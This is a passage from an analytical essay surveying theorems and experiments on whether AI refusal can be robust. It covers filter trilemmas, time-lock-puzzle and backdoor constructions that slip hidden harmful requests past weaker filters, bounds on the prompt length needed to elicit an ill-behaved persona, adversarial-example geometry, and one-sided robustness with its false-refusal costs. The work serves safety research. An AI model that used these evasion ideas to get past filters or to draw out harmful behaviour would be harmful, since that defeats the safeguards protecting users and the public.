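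Continuity is a doubtful assumption for text, since there is nothing between one token and the next. Bhatt and colleagues fill in scores between the real prompts, but then the troublesome prompt *z* may be one that nobody can type. They also prove separately that, for a finite set of prompts, a rewriter that makes every output safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must give at least two different prompts the same rewritten version. This is because if it turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *v*, it also leaves *v* as *v*. This is hardly a drawback for refusal, which aims to give many harmful requests the same reply.

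Images fit the assumptions better. If the text is held fixed, the possible images form a connected cube, apart from the rounding of pixel values to 256 levels. A neural network that cleans images before the model reads them is also normally continuous. Such a network usually alters even safe images, but a relaxed version of the theorem allows for that. If cleaning changes the scores of safe images by at most ε, some image at the threshold τ still scores at least τ − ε after cleaning. A developer therefore can't rely on cleaning alone to bring every image well below the threshold, and also needs a component that can refuse.

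Bhatt and colleagues say their theorems do not cover several measures, including safety training, changes to the model's architecture, discrete classifiers, output filters and human review. The trilemma therefore limits only one kind of component and has no bearing on whether a developer can train the model itself to refuse.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Many deployed filters reject prompts outright, so the trilemma doesn't apply to them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove a limit on these filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), using cryptography instead of continuity. They assume the filter has much less computing power than the model, which is common in practice because a large filter would be slow and expensive.

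Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a way of hiding a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation. In their version, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. No much faster way is known without the prime factors of *n*, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. The puzzle's maker knows the factors and can take a shortcut.

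An example with *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10 shows the shortcut. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 77. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can get the same answer faster by replacing the exponent 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, and calculating 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use values of *n* so large that finding the factors is impractical.

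Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to construct a model *M′* from an ordinary model *M* and a source of highly varied innocent prompts. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and conceals the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. *M′* checks every prompt for a puzzle, solves any it finds, and responds to the hidden request as *M* would. On nearly all innocent prompts, *M′* behaves exactly like *M*.

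The theorem is that if the puzzles are secure, no filter that runs much faster than *M′* can reliably tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The theorem requires the filter to accept innocent prompts, so the filter must let the attacker's through too.

"Much faster" here means that if *M′* needs about *t* steps, the filter takes fewer than about *t*^ε steps, for some ε below 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to a million steps, but not a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

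Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold against any practical filter, even one stronger than the model. In these proofs, the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a published key that the attacker uses to encrypt requests. Both arrangements resemble a deliberately planted back door more than an ordinary failure of refusal.

### How much a contrived model proves

One objection is that nobody would build *M′*. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of the paper, that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it cannot see. Its filter has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants one filter for all models, but it is less convincing for a company that filters a model it trained itself, because the theorem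 doesn't show that the company's model resembles *M′*.

They also point out that security flaws that seemed artificial have later caused real losses. Their example is a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) offers some more direct evidence. It reports a related test in which filters on several commercial models let through disguised requests that the models could interpret. The test shows a real gap between those filters and models, but a better filter might close it, whereas the theorem rules out such a fix for *M′*.

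The same article describes the result as showing that jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety measures, will always exist if safety gets fewer computing resources than capability. But the theorem proves only that some models defeat every filter much weaker than they are.

The construction in the proof is dangerous only if the underlying model, *M*, is willing to answer the hidden request. After solving the puzzle, *M′* responds to that request as *M* would, so if *M* refuses it when it is stated openly, *M′* refuses it too. This agrees with Ball and colleagues' own conclusion that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model. They argue that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and they recommend that auditors get access to a model's weights.

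Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier, with much less rigour, in *Jailbreak Paradox*. They argue that a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one, because the stronger model will have some skill that the weaker one lacks, such as reading Tamil. But a filter that can't read Tamil could still catch every Tamil jailbreak by rejecting all Tamil prompts, though it would also refuse many innocent people. Ball and colleagues avoid this gap in the argument by making the attacker's prompts look like the innocent ones that the filter has to accept.

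### Filters on the output

A filter that reads the model's reply has more information to use, and Ball and colleagues note that such a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in the reply. Their theorem concerns harm that is hard to recognise. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

One impossibility proof shows that for every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's safe outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The measure of harm represents what would eventually happen in the world, so neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

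Both the model and the measure of harm are constructed for the proof, and the harm is undetectable because it is hidden in a puzzle. This is a reasonable description of plans whose consequences take years to appear. It fits weapon instructions poorly, since they are dangerous because a reader can understand and follow them, and a capable filter can usually understand them too. For the requests that models are mainly trained to refuse, the theorem is therefore much weaker evidence against output filters than the other theorem is against small prompt filters.

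Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts, as in the trilemma, but without assuming continuity. They show that an attacker can get past such a filter if the hidden request survives the kinds of edits the filter makes. Their construction uses watermarks, which are hidden marks designed to survive editing of a text, so the result depends on which edits a watermark can withstand.

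### Prompts that bring out an unwanted component

The theorems about filters don't cover the model's own training. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) addresses it directly. Its theorem needs more than a nonzero chance of bad behaviour to guarantee that some prompt will produce it, although people often summarise the result as if that chance were enough.

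They treat the model as a probability distribution over text, and assume that it is a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model reads any prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to 1. The theorem requires P₋ to have an average score of at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also requires the two components to remain distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ averages more than β, however much text came before.

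Under these conditions, there is a prompt of about

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The proof works like updating on evidence. The model's next sentence depends on which component is more likely to have produced the text so far. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by around *e*^β, and after enough sentences P₋ dominates even if α was tiny.

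The logarithm makes this bound discouraging for developers. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, an ill-behaved component with a weight of one in a billion needs a prompt of about five sentences. If training cuts that weight to one in a trillion, the prompt needs fewer than two more sentences.

The theorem also extends to some common protections. If the developer puts a fixed safety instruction before the user's prompt, the prompt length at which the theorem guarantees a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count in favour of P₊, so the attacker needs more text overall. If the developer samples *n* replies and keeps the best, the guaranteed length grows by only ln(*n*)/β, or about 1.4 sentences for a thousand replies with β = 5.

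### What the mixture assumption leaves out

The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of harmful output. The model must contain something like a persistent bad persona, and a prompt must be able to bring it out. A model that writes one harmful sentence in a million at random, whatever the prompt, has a nonzero chance of harm that no prompt can raise. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because occasional random errors do not add up to a component that keeps behaving badly.

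Training might break either condition, by removing the persona or by making the two components treat users' text the same way, so that nothing a user writes shifts the weights much. The theorem gives no reason to think either is impossible, but it shows that making the persona rarer is a poor substitute.

The experiments support the mechanism, but they have limitations. Nobody knows how to extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023, changed its behaviour after about three sentences of text typical of the stand-in, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. But the experiments tested agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are quite different from refusing requests for dangerous help. The estimated β was also about five times larger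 after the model's safety training than before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, extend this line of work from single sentences to longer answers. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never removes them, and that an attacker who rewords a request can shift the probabilities of the model's answers by a distance of up to ε toward harm. Their theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", puts the chance that a jailbreak exists for a randomly drawn trained model at no less than

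1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(*a* + ε√(*n* − 1))).

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, *a* depends on how many of them are harmful, and Φ is the normal probability function from the isoperimetric inequality. Dimension matters again, but this time it is the number of possible answers rather than the number of pixels.

The factor γₛ measures how densely trained models cluster in the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach, compared with models spread evenly over all possible behaviour. If training concentrates models there, γₛ is large and the formula gives no information, much as a high density made the cube theorem uninformative. The assumption about ε is also strong, because robust training is designed to reduce how far a rewording can shift the answers.

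Su and colleagues used their analysis to improve training. Standard safety training penalises a model for drifting from its earlier version, which also keeps it close to that version's harmful answers. For harmful prompts, they instead measured drift from the earlier model's answers to a safer version of the prompt. The average success rate of attacks fell from 42% to 37% on one set of tests and from 28% to 21% on another, while a helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. These gains are modest, but they show that training can make failures less frequent even when it provably can't eliminate them.

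### Continuity, dimension or neither

The trilemma depends on continuity but not on dimension, since it holds for prompts arranged along a single line. The filtering theorems of Ball and colleagues and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues depend on neither. The filtering theorems require secure puzzles, innocent prompts varied enough to conceal a puzzle, and, for prompt filters, a large gap in computing power between the filter and the model. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues requires only that the model have a bad component that persists and that prompts can strengthen.

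Adding image input makes the trilemma's assumptions more realistic. It also makes the filtering theorem's variety condition easier to satisfy, because images vary far more than short texts do. The result of Wolf and colleagues, however, applies equally to text-only models, so it would still apply if a developer made image input perfectly robust.

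## The case that a robust model can exist: real images fill little of the space

The geometric theorems assume that data is spread out, but recognisable pictures occupy only a tiny part of the cube of possible images. If real inputs leave most of the space empty, a classifier can put its boundaries in the empty parts, far from any input it has to classify correctly.

### Robustness requires data that fills little volume

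Pal, Sulam and Vidal turn this idea into two theorems. The first is that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability on a set of very small volume. They call such data "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure, a property that makes robustness harder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.

In the theorem, inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, a little away from its edge, and the attacker may move an input by an L2 distance of up to ε. The classifier's robust error, δ, is the share of inputs that it gets wrong under the worst allowed move. The proof has four steps:

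1. The robust error is an average over classes, so at least one class has a robust error of δ or less. Let *A* be the region that the classifier assigns to that class.
2. An input is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside *A*. Call the set of such points the core of *A*. At least 1 − δ of the class's probability lies in the core.
3. Thickening the core by ε in every direction gives a set that still fits inside *A*. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how small a thickened shape can be, then gives Vol(*A*)^(1/*n*) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/*n*) + ε Vol(*B*)^(1/*n*), where *B* is the ball of radius 1.
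4. *A* fits inside *B*, so the inequality still holds with Vol(*A*) in place of Vol(*B*). Rearranging it gives Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ Vol(*A*).

For a 224 by 224 colour image and ε = 0.01, the core fills at most one part in 10⁶⁵⁷ of *A*. This condition is milder than it sounds, because shrinking a ball's radius by 1% reduces its volume by the same factor. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, so data can meet the condition and still look quite spread out.

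The theorem also guarantees little about rare classes. Pal and colleagues give the example of data that is 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust even if the data is only very weakly localized. Similarly, if 1% of requests are harmful, a model that answers everything has a robust error of only 1%. When the classes are equally common, the theorem applies to each class with a somewhat larger error allowance, and a guarantee for each class is closer to what refusal needs.

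### Localized classes also have to be apart

Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small set. The second theorem therefore also assumes that the classes are separated. If each class has a set containing at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

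The classifier in the proof assigns a point to a class if the point is within ε of that class's set and not within ε of any other. If an input is in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the others, moving it by up to ε leaves it within ε of its own set and more than ε from the rest, so the classifier still classifies it correctly. Only the remaining inputs, at most δ + γ of the total, can be misclassified.

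Pal and colleagues illustrate the theorem on a sphere, with one class packed within 0.1 radians of a pole and the other spread evenly over the rest. The density at the pole has no upper limit, so the formula that Shafahi and colleagues proved for spheres gives no guarantee. But the classifier is only modestly robust, since a move of 0.01 takes 10% of the packed class across the boundary and a move of 0.1 takes all of it. Packing the two classes around opposite poles makes it much more robust.

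Both theorems are about whether a robust classifier exists, and neither gives a general way to find one. Pal and colleagues note that their results are compatible with proofs that finding a robust classifier can take too much computation.

### How much of the space real images fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the localization condition on their pictures of seeds, food and generated scenes. For each class, they fitted a box around all the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated its volume. For an average food class at 96 by 96 pixels, the box fills about one part in 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the cube. The box's typical side (the geometric mean) is about a tenth of a pixel's full range.

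The boxes shrink as resolution rises, but part of the shrinkage may be an artefact. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, cropping and filtering the originals. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and a box fitted to so few points is likely to be too thin in some directions. But this effect is too small to explain the gap between these volumes and those of spread-out data.

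They did not measure separation, which they regard as generally intractable for real images. Their figures do allow a crude comparison, however, between the box for an average class and the box for the whole set of images. At 64 by 64 pixels it looks like this, with the L2 change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images in the last column:

| Images | Typical side, average class | Typical side, whole set | Ratio | L2 change needed |
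|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| Food | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Generated pictures | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.9 |

The generated pictures are the most localized and the easiest to attack. They are classed by which of ten image generators made them, and each class's box is nearly as wide as the box for the whole set, which suggests that the classes overlap or lie close together. Three sets of images are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this order from the second theorem, with separation between classes mattering more than small volume.

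### What trained networks do with the empty space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that networks are fragile because they confidently assign labels throughout the space that real images leave empty. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network assigned over 90% confidence to a label such as "cat". They repeated this many times and estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied substantially.

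For CIFAR-10, real images of one class varied in about 10 directions, while the images that an undefended network accepted varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. For the full-size CLIP encoder, real images varied in about 20 directions and accepted images in more than 135,000 of 150,528. The number for accepted images was similar when the target description was a string of random letters.

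These figures partly reflect the method, because each search began from fresh static and the results were bound to differ in nearly every direction. A robust classifier's regions can't be 20-dimensional either, since they must contain a ball around each real image. But the experiment does show that a search from almost any starting point can find an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, although even the most robust had regions of far higher dimension than real images. This suggests that the problem lies in how networks extend their decisions beyond the data, which a different training method might change, rather than in the fixed geometry of the data.

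### How much error is unavoidable

The theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody shows that errors are close to most inputs when the data has strong concentration of measure. *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, by Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, estimates how strong this concentration is in real image sets. It assumes that a classifier must get some share of images wrong, and estimates the smallest share of images that could then lie within the attacker's reach of an error.

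Nobody can check every possible arrangement, so the researchers searched a family of simple shapes. For L-infinity attacks, they found dense clusters of similar images, drew boxes around them and placed the errors everywhere outside the boxes. For L2 attacks, they built the error region from balls. They chose each region using training images and then counted how many test images it reached. They compared the results with robustly trained models from 2018 and 2019:

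| Images and attack | Best region found: error before and after attack | Trained model: error before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits, L2 1.5 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

A better search could find a region with less error after the attack, so the error for the best region found is an estimate of the most that concentration can force. On CIFAR-10, concentration therefore accounts for at most about 29 points of the trained model's 53% error. For digits under L-infinity attacks, the trained model's error was already close to the estimate.

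The L2 results for CIFAR-10 show that real images are far from the idealized data of the theorems. An error region containing 5.14% of the test images grew to only 5.83% when expanded by a distance of 0.49. If pixel values were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, the isoperimetric inequality would force that region to grow to at least 63%. The results differ because real pixels vary together. For example, photographs differ greatly in overall brightness, so few images lie within 0.49 of a boundary between very bright images and the rest. A region with a flat boundary did almost as well as the balls in the experiment, growing from 5.27% to 5.93%.

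However, an error region only describes where a classifier would be wrong. The classifier would also have to be right everywhere else, and the researchers acknowledge that finding such a classifier might be much harder or even infeasible.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Even if a robust classifier exists, it might have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues construct a problem in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

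Each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The input also has *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. If η = 3/√*d*, a single weak feature is almost useless, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can give the weak features exactly the distribution they have under the opposite label. With 150,528 weak features, 2η is about 0.015, so the strong feature hardly changes.

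The problem is inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. Without an attack, this happens on 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack, it happens on 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell whether such an input has been attacked. If its ordinary accuracy is 99%, it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these inputs, because doing so more often would lower that accuracy by more than one percentage point. Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. On the other 5% of attacked inputs, every feature points to the wrong label, and getting those right would lower ordinary accuracy by more than it would raise accuracy under attack.

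By the same calculation, a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. For refusal, a developer might well prefer that classifier to one with 99% ordinary accuracy and 19% robust accuracy, but the fragile model would score higher on tests that use ordinary requests.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the changed inputs in this construction are not proper adversarial examples, because they can become more typical of the other class, which would change the correct answer. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the wrong label by about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right one by only 19 to one, so anyone who didn't know about the attack would be right to change their answer.

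The objection fails for refusal when the harm is in the text. If the weak features are image details that usually accompany harmless requests, changing them doesn't make a request for weapon instructions harmless, so a model that relies on them to decide whether to refuse has made a real mistake.

### Classes that are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that standard image sets don't resemble the construction. They measured the L-infinity distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.21, or about 54/255, while attacks in experiments usually change values by up to 8/255. Across four image sets, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual attack size, after they removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some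 very noisy images.

They then prove that such data has a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If images with different labels are at least 2*r* apart, the classifier can score each class by the input's distance from the nearest possible image of that class, divided by *r*, and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of a dog has a dog score of 0 and a score of at least 2 for every other class. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/*r*, meaning that it changes by at most 1/*r* per unit of distance. Changing the image by up to *r* therefore leaves the dog score at no more than 1 and the others at no less than 1. If the CIFAR-10 measurement held for all possible images, this classifier would withstand changes of nearly 27/255.

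In Tsipras and colleagues' construction, by contrast, the classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions extend without limit. Their theorem also holds only for attacks at least as large as the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues conclude that image classification has no intrinsic tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. The L-infinity distance between two photographs is the largest difference between any of their thousands of corresponding pixel values, so it is usually large even when they show the same thing. Apart from near-duplicates, images with different labels would probably be far apart even if someone assigned the labels at random. The theorem would then imply that a robust classifier exists for those meaningless labels too. Separation in a sample shows that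 a robust rule can fit that sample, but the rule may fail on new images.

This gap appears in their own results, where a network with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. Yang and colleagues blame training methods that generalise poorly, and they found that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. Part of the problem may also be the number of examples that robustness requires. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that, even when a flat boundary separates two classes by a wide margin, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow in proportion to the dimension of the data, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not.

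### When classes touch

Harmful and harmless requests probably have no clean gap between them, so results that allow classes to meet are more relevant to refusal. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider two classes whose densities cross at a boundary, which is where the most accurate classifier changes its decision. They prove that the most robust classifier's boundary is never far from this one. For attacks of size ε, the distance is at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

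An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(*d*+2)), where *d* is the dimension. For ε = 0.01 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is 0.9985, so shrinking the attack barely changed the bound. The new rates don't deteriorate this way, although for smooth boundaries the constant typically still grows in proportion to *d*. The guarantee may therefore be too loose to use for large images. A small shift in the boundary could also affect many inputs if much of the probability lies close to it.

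Morris and colleagues say their result complements earlier tradeoffs, which they describe as limits on simple classifiers. But the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, one of those tradeoffs, covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' construction takes only two values, so the data lacks the continuous densities that Morris and colleagues require.

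Research on vision encoders suggests that at least part of the observed tradeoff comes from the training method. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder one at a time with those of an adversarially trained version. Replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy on one image set from 0% to 55%, under changes of up to 4/255. Also replacing the first attention block, the next part of the network, raised it to about 81%, and replacing later layers added little. On images unlike those used for adversarial training, replacing the deeper layers lowered both ordinary and robust accuracy.

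Nie and colleagues then left the ordinary encoder unchanged except for small additions near its input, one of which blurs fine detail. Across 16 image sets, ordinary accuracy averaged 10.8 points higher and robustness 4.4 points higher than with a standard form of adversarial training. On the original training distribution, though, ordinary accuracy still fell as the early layers became more robust.

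### Are harmful and harmless requests far apart?

Yang and colleagues took their measurements on digits and objects, and they warn that tasks such as identifying criminal activity involve a much broader notion of robustness. A comparable measurement for refusal would need image-text pairs with agreed labels, and a measure of distance between pairs that accounts for both image and text. Experiments that find where a slight rewording switches a model from refusing to answering don't provide this, because they show where the model stops refusing rather than where it should.

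Requests whose text is harmful by itself are the easiest for the defender. If a system correctly judges the text separately and refuses whenever the text alone is harmful, changing the image cannot make it comply with these requests. This is stronger proof that a robust model can exist than any theorem about natural images provides, though such a system would wrongly refuse requests that the image shows to be innocent.

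When the harm depends on what the image shows, the evidence about objects also applies fairly well. There is no obvious reason why photographs of cakes and pipe bombs should be closer together than photographs of cats and dogs.

Text inside an image is a harder case. An L2 limit of 12.2 lets an attacker turn 49 black pixels white, which is enough to alter about three letters of small print. That may turn a harmful instruction into a harmless one or the reverse, so a harmful image and a harmless one can lie within this limit of each other. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 rules out the edit. Whether harmful and harmless images are separated therefore depends on how distance is measured as well as on the images.

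Harmful and harmless requests may not be separated at all when the difference lies in who is asking. A locksmith and a burglar may send the same photograph of a lock with the same question. The distance between their requests is zero, so no classifier that sees only the request can be right about both. Extra context helps on ordinary requests, since most people who say they are locksmiths are telling the truth, but an attacker can easily make the same claim. Such claims resemble the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues, because a model that relies on them becomes more accurate on honest users but easier to deceive.

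### Human vision as an existence argument

Pal and colleagues offer human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. People recognise objects well despite small L2 changes to an image, though Pal and colleagues acknowledge that this robustness is imperfect. People sometimes confuse a 6 with a badly written 5, but tiny changes to a clear digit don't fool them. Most inputs are apparently not close to one that people get wrong, unlike in the idealized high-dimensional examples.

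This argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers usually compute adversarial images from a network's gradient, and nobody can compute the corresponding gradient for a person, so a person shown an image made to fool a network faces an easier test than the network did. People also supply the labels for most image sets, so some of the agreement between human judgement and the labels is built in. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore, so human vision may also sacrifice accuracy for robustness.

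The argument applies only to the perception part of refusal. People can still recognize a pipe bomb in a picture when every pixel has changed slightly, so a vision encoder plausibly could too. Deciding whether to help the person who sent the picture is a different skill, and even people who see well can be fooled by a false explanation of why someone wants help.

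## The case for a weaker guarantee: refusal must hold in one direction only

The results so far mostly treat both kinds of error alike. A robust classifier of cats and dogs, for example, must recognise both animals, whichever picture an attacker changes. Refusal is less symmetrical, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon gains by turning a refusal into an answer but not by turning an answer into a refusal. On the third view, a model therefore needs robustness only on harmful requests. It must still answer harmless requests as users actually send them, but it may refuse them once someone has added adversarial noise.

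Pfrommer and colleagues define this one-sided robustness for any two-class classifier in which one class, such as spam or malware, is "sensitive". If the classifier puts an input in the sensitive class, no perturbation up to a stated size may move it out. Inputs in the other class need no such protection.

A one-sided guarantee is easier to prove. Pfrommer and colleagues use a score that is a convex function of the input's features, where a positive score means the sensitive class. A convex function never drops below its tangent plane, so the score and its slope at one input limit how far the score can fall nearby. In the simplest case, if the score is 2 and its slope has length 4, no change with an L2 size below 0.5 can bring the score to zero. Nothing limits how fast the score can rise, so the method can't protect the other class. Convexity also means that if the classifier accepts two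 inputs as harmless, it must accept any blend of them. Despite this restriction, such a classifier can perfectly separate the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10's training set. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-sided idea to requests that combine text and an image, certifying only "unsafe" decisions.

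A one-sided guarantee is enough only if attackers never want the model to refuse, and that assumption may not hold. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attacker who can attach an image to another person's request. That attacker might want the model to refuse the request, and a one-sided guarantee would not protect the person who made it.

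### Why impossibility cannot be absolute

A model can always refuse everything, so a theorem that reliable refusal is impossible must require the model to stay useful in some way. In the trilemma of Bhatt and colleagues, the rewriter has to leave safe prompts unchanged. They point out that without this condition, a continuous rewriter could make every output safe by turning every prompt into the same safe prompt, but the model would then give everyone the same response. They list defenses that give up usefulness among those their theorem does not rule out.

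Most models lie somewhere between refusing everything and answering everything. In the framework of Pfrommer and colleagues, a single threshold moves a classifier along this range. At the extreme where it refuses everything, every harmful input has an infinite robust radius, but the classifier gets every harmless input wrong. The practical value of a given radius depends on how many false refusals it requires.

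### The price in false refusals

Let *H* be the set of harmful requests, and suppose an attacker may change a request by up to *r*. The model receives only the changed request. To refuse every harmful request under every allowed change, it must refuse everything within *r* of *H*, including any harmless requests there. The lowest possible false refusal rate is therefore the probability that a harmless request lies within *r* of a harmful one. A model that refuses only the requests within *r* of *H* achieves this rate, though perhaps nobody knows how to build one.

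If the text alone makes a request harmful, changing the picture leaves it harmful, so the guarantee doesn't make the model refuse any harmless requests. If the harm depends on the picture, the guarantee should still make the model refuse few harmless requests for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, because a person could hardly tell two pictures that close apart.

A one-directional guarantee also halves the gap needed between harmful and harmless inputs. Robustness in both directions requires them to be more than 2*r* apart, because the attacker can move both. If the attacker moves only harmful inputs, a gap of more than *r* is enough. If all possible images from different classes were as far apart as those Yang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10, this would raise the possible radius from nearly 27/255 to nearly 54/255.

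A ban on all misses can be too strict, since some harmful requests may be almost identical to harmless ones. A developer can instead accept a small miss rate and not try to refuse the harmful requests that would cause the most false refusals. The false refusal rate the developer must accept is then the lowest that any choice of these exceptions allows within the miss rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Harmless requests have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful ones have mean 6 and the same standard deviation. The attacker can lower a harmful request's score by *r*, and the developer allows one miss in 10,000.

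After the attack, harmful scores have mean 6 − *r*. About one in 10,000 normally distributed values falls more than 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold must be 6 − *r* − 3.72 = 2.28 − *r*. The share of harmless requests above that threshold is Φ(*r* − 2.28), where Φ is the normal probability function.

| Attacker's reach, *r* | Threshold | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
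| 0 | 2.28 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 39% |
| 3 | −0.72 | 76% |

At *r* = 3 the threshold is below the average harmless score, so the model refuses most harmless requests. If the developer accepted one miss in a hundred instead, the model would refuse 25% of harmless requests.

More generally, if the two means are *s* apart, the false refusal rate is Φ(3.72 + *r* − *s*), which depends only on the difference *s* − *r*. At *r* = 3, raising the separation from 6 to 9 brings the rate back to 1.1%, and raising it to 12 brings it below one in ten million. A developer who can't limit the attacker's reach can therefore get the same benefit from a model that separates the two groups better.

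The figures don't depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose the inputs themselves are normally distributed in both groups, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 6 apart. By the isoperimetric inequality, a model that keeps misses under attack to one in 10,000 can answer at most a share Φ(−3.72 − *r*) of unchanged harmful inputs. Among all sets that contain this share of harmful inputs, a half-space contains the largest share of harmless inputs, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The threshold rule from the table answers the inputs in such a half-space, so no other rule does better. High dimension makes errors hard to avoid only if the attacker's reach grows faster than the distance between the groups.

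That reach depends heavily on what the score measures. In the earlier calculation for a limit of 8/255, an attacker could move a randomly weighted score by almost 40 standard deviations but overall brightness by only about 0.3. Brightness is a poor guide to harm, but if a model had a feature that was equally hard to shift and separated harmful from harmless requests by 6 standard deviations, it would need to refuse only about 2.4% of harmless requests. If an attacker could shift that feature by 40 standard deviations, the model would have to refuse practically all of them.

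### When the attacker can change both groups

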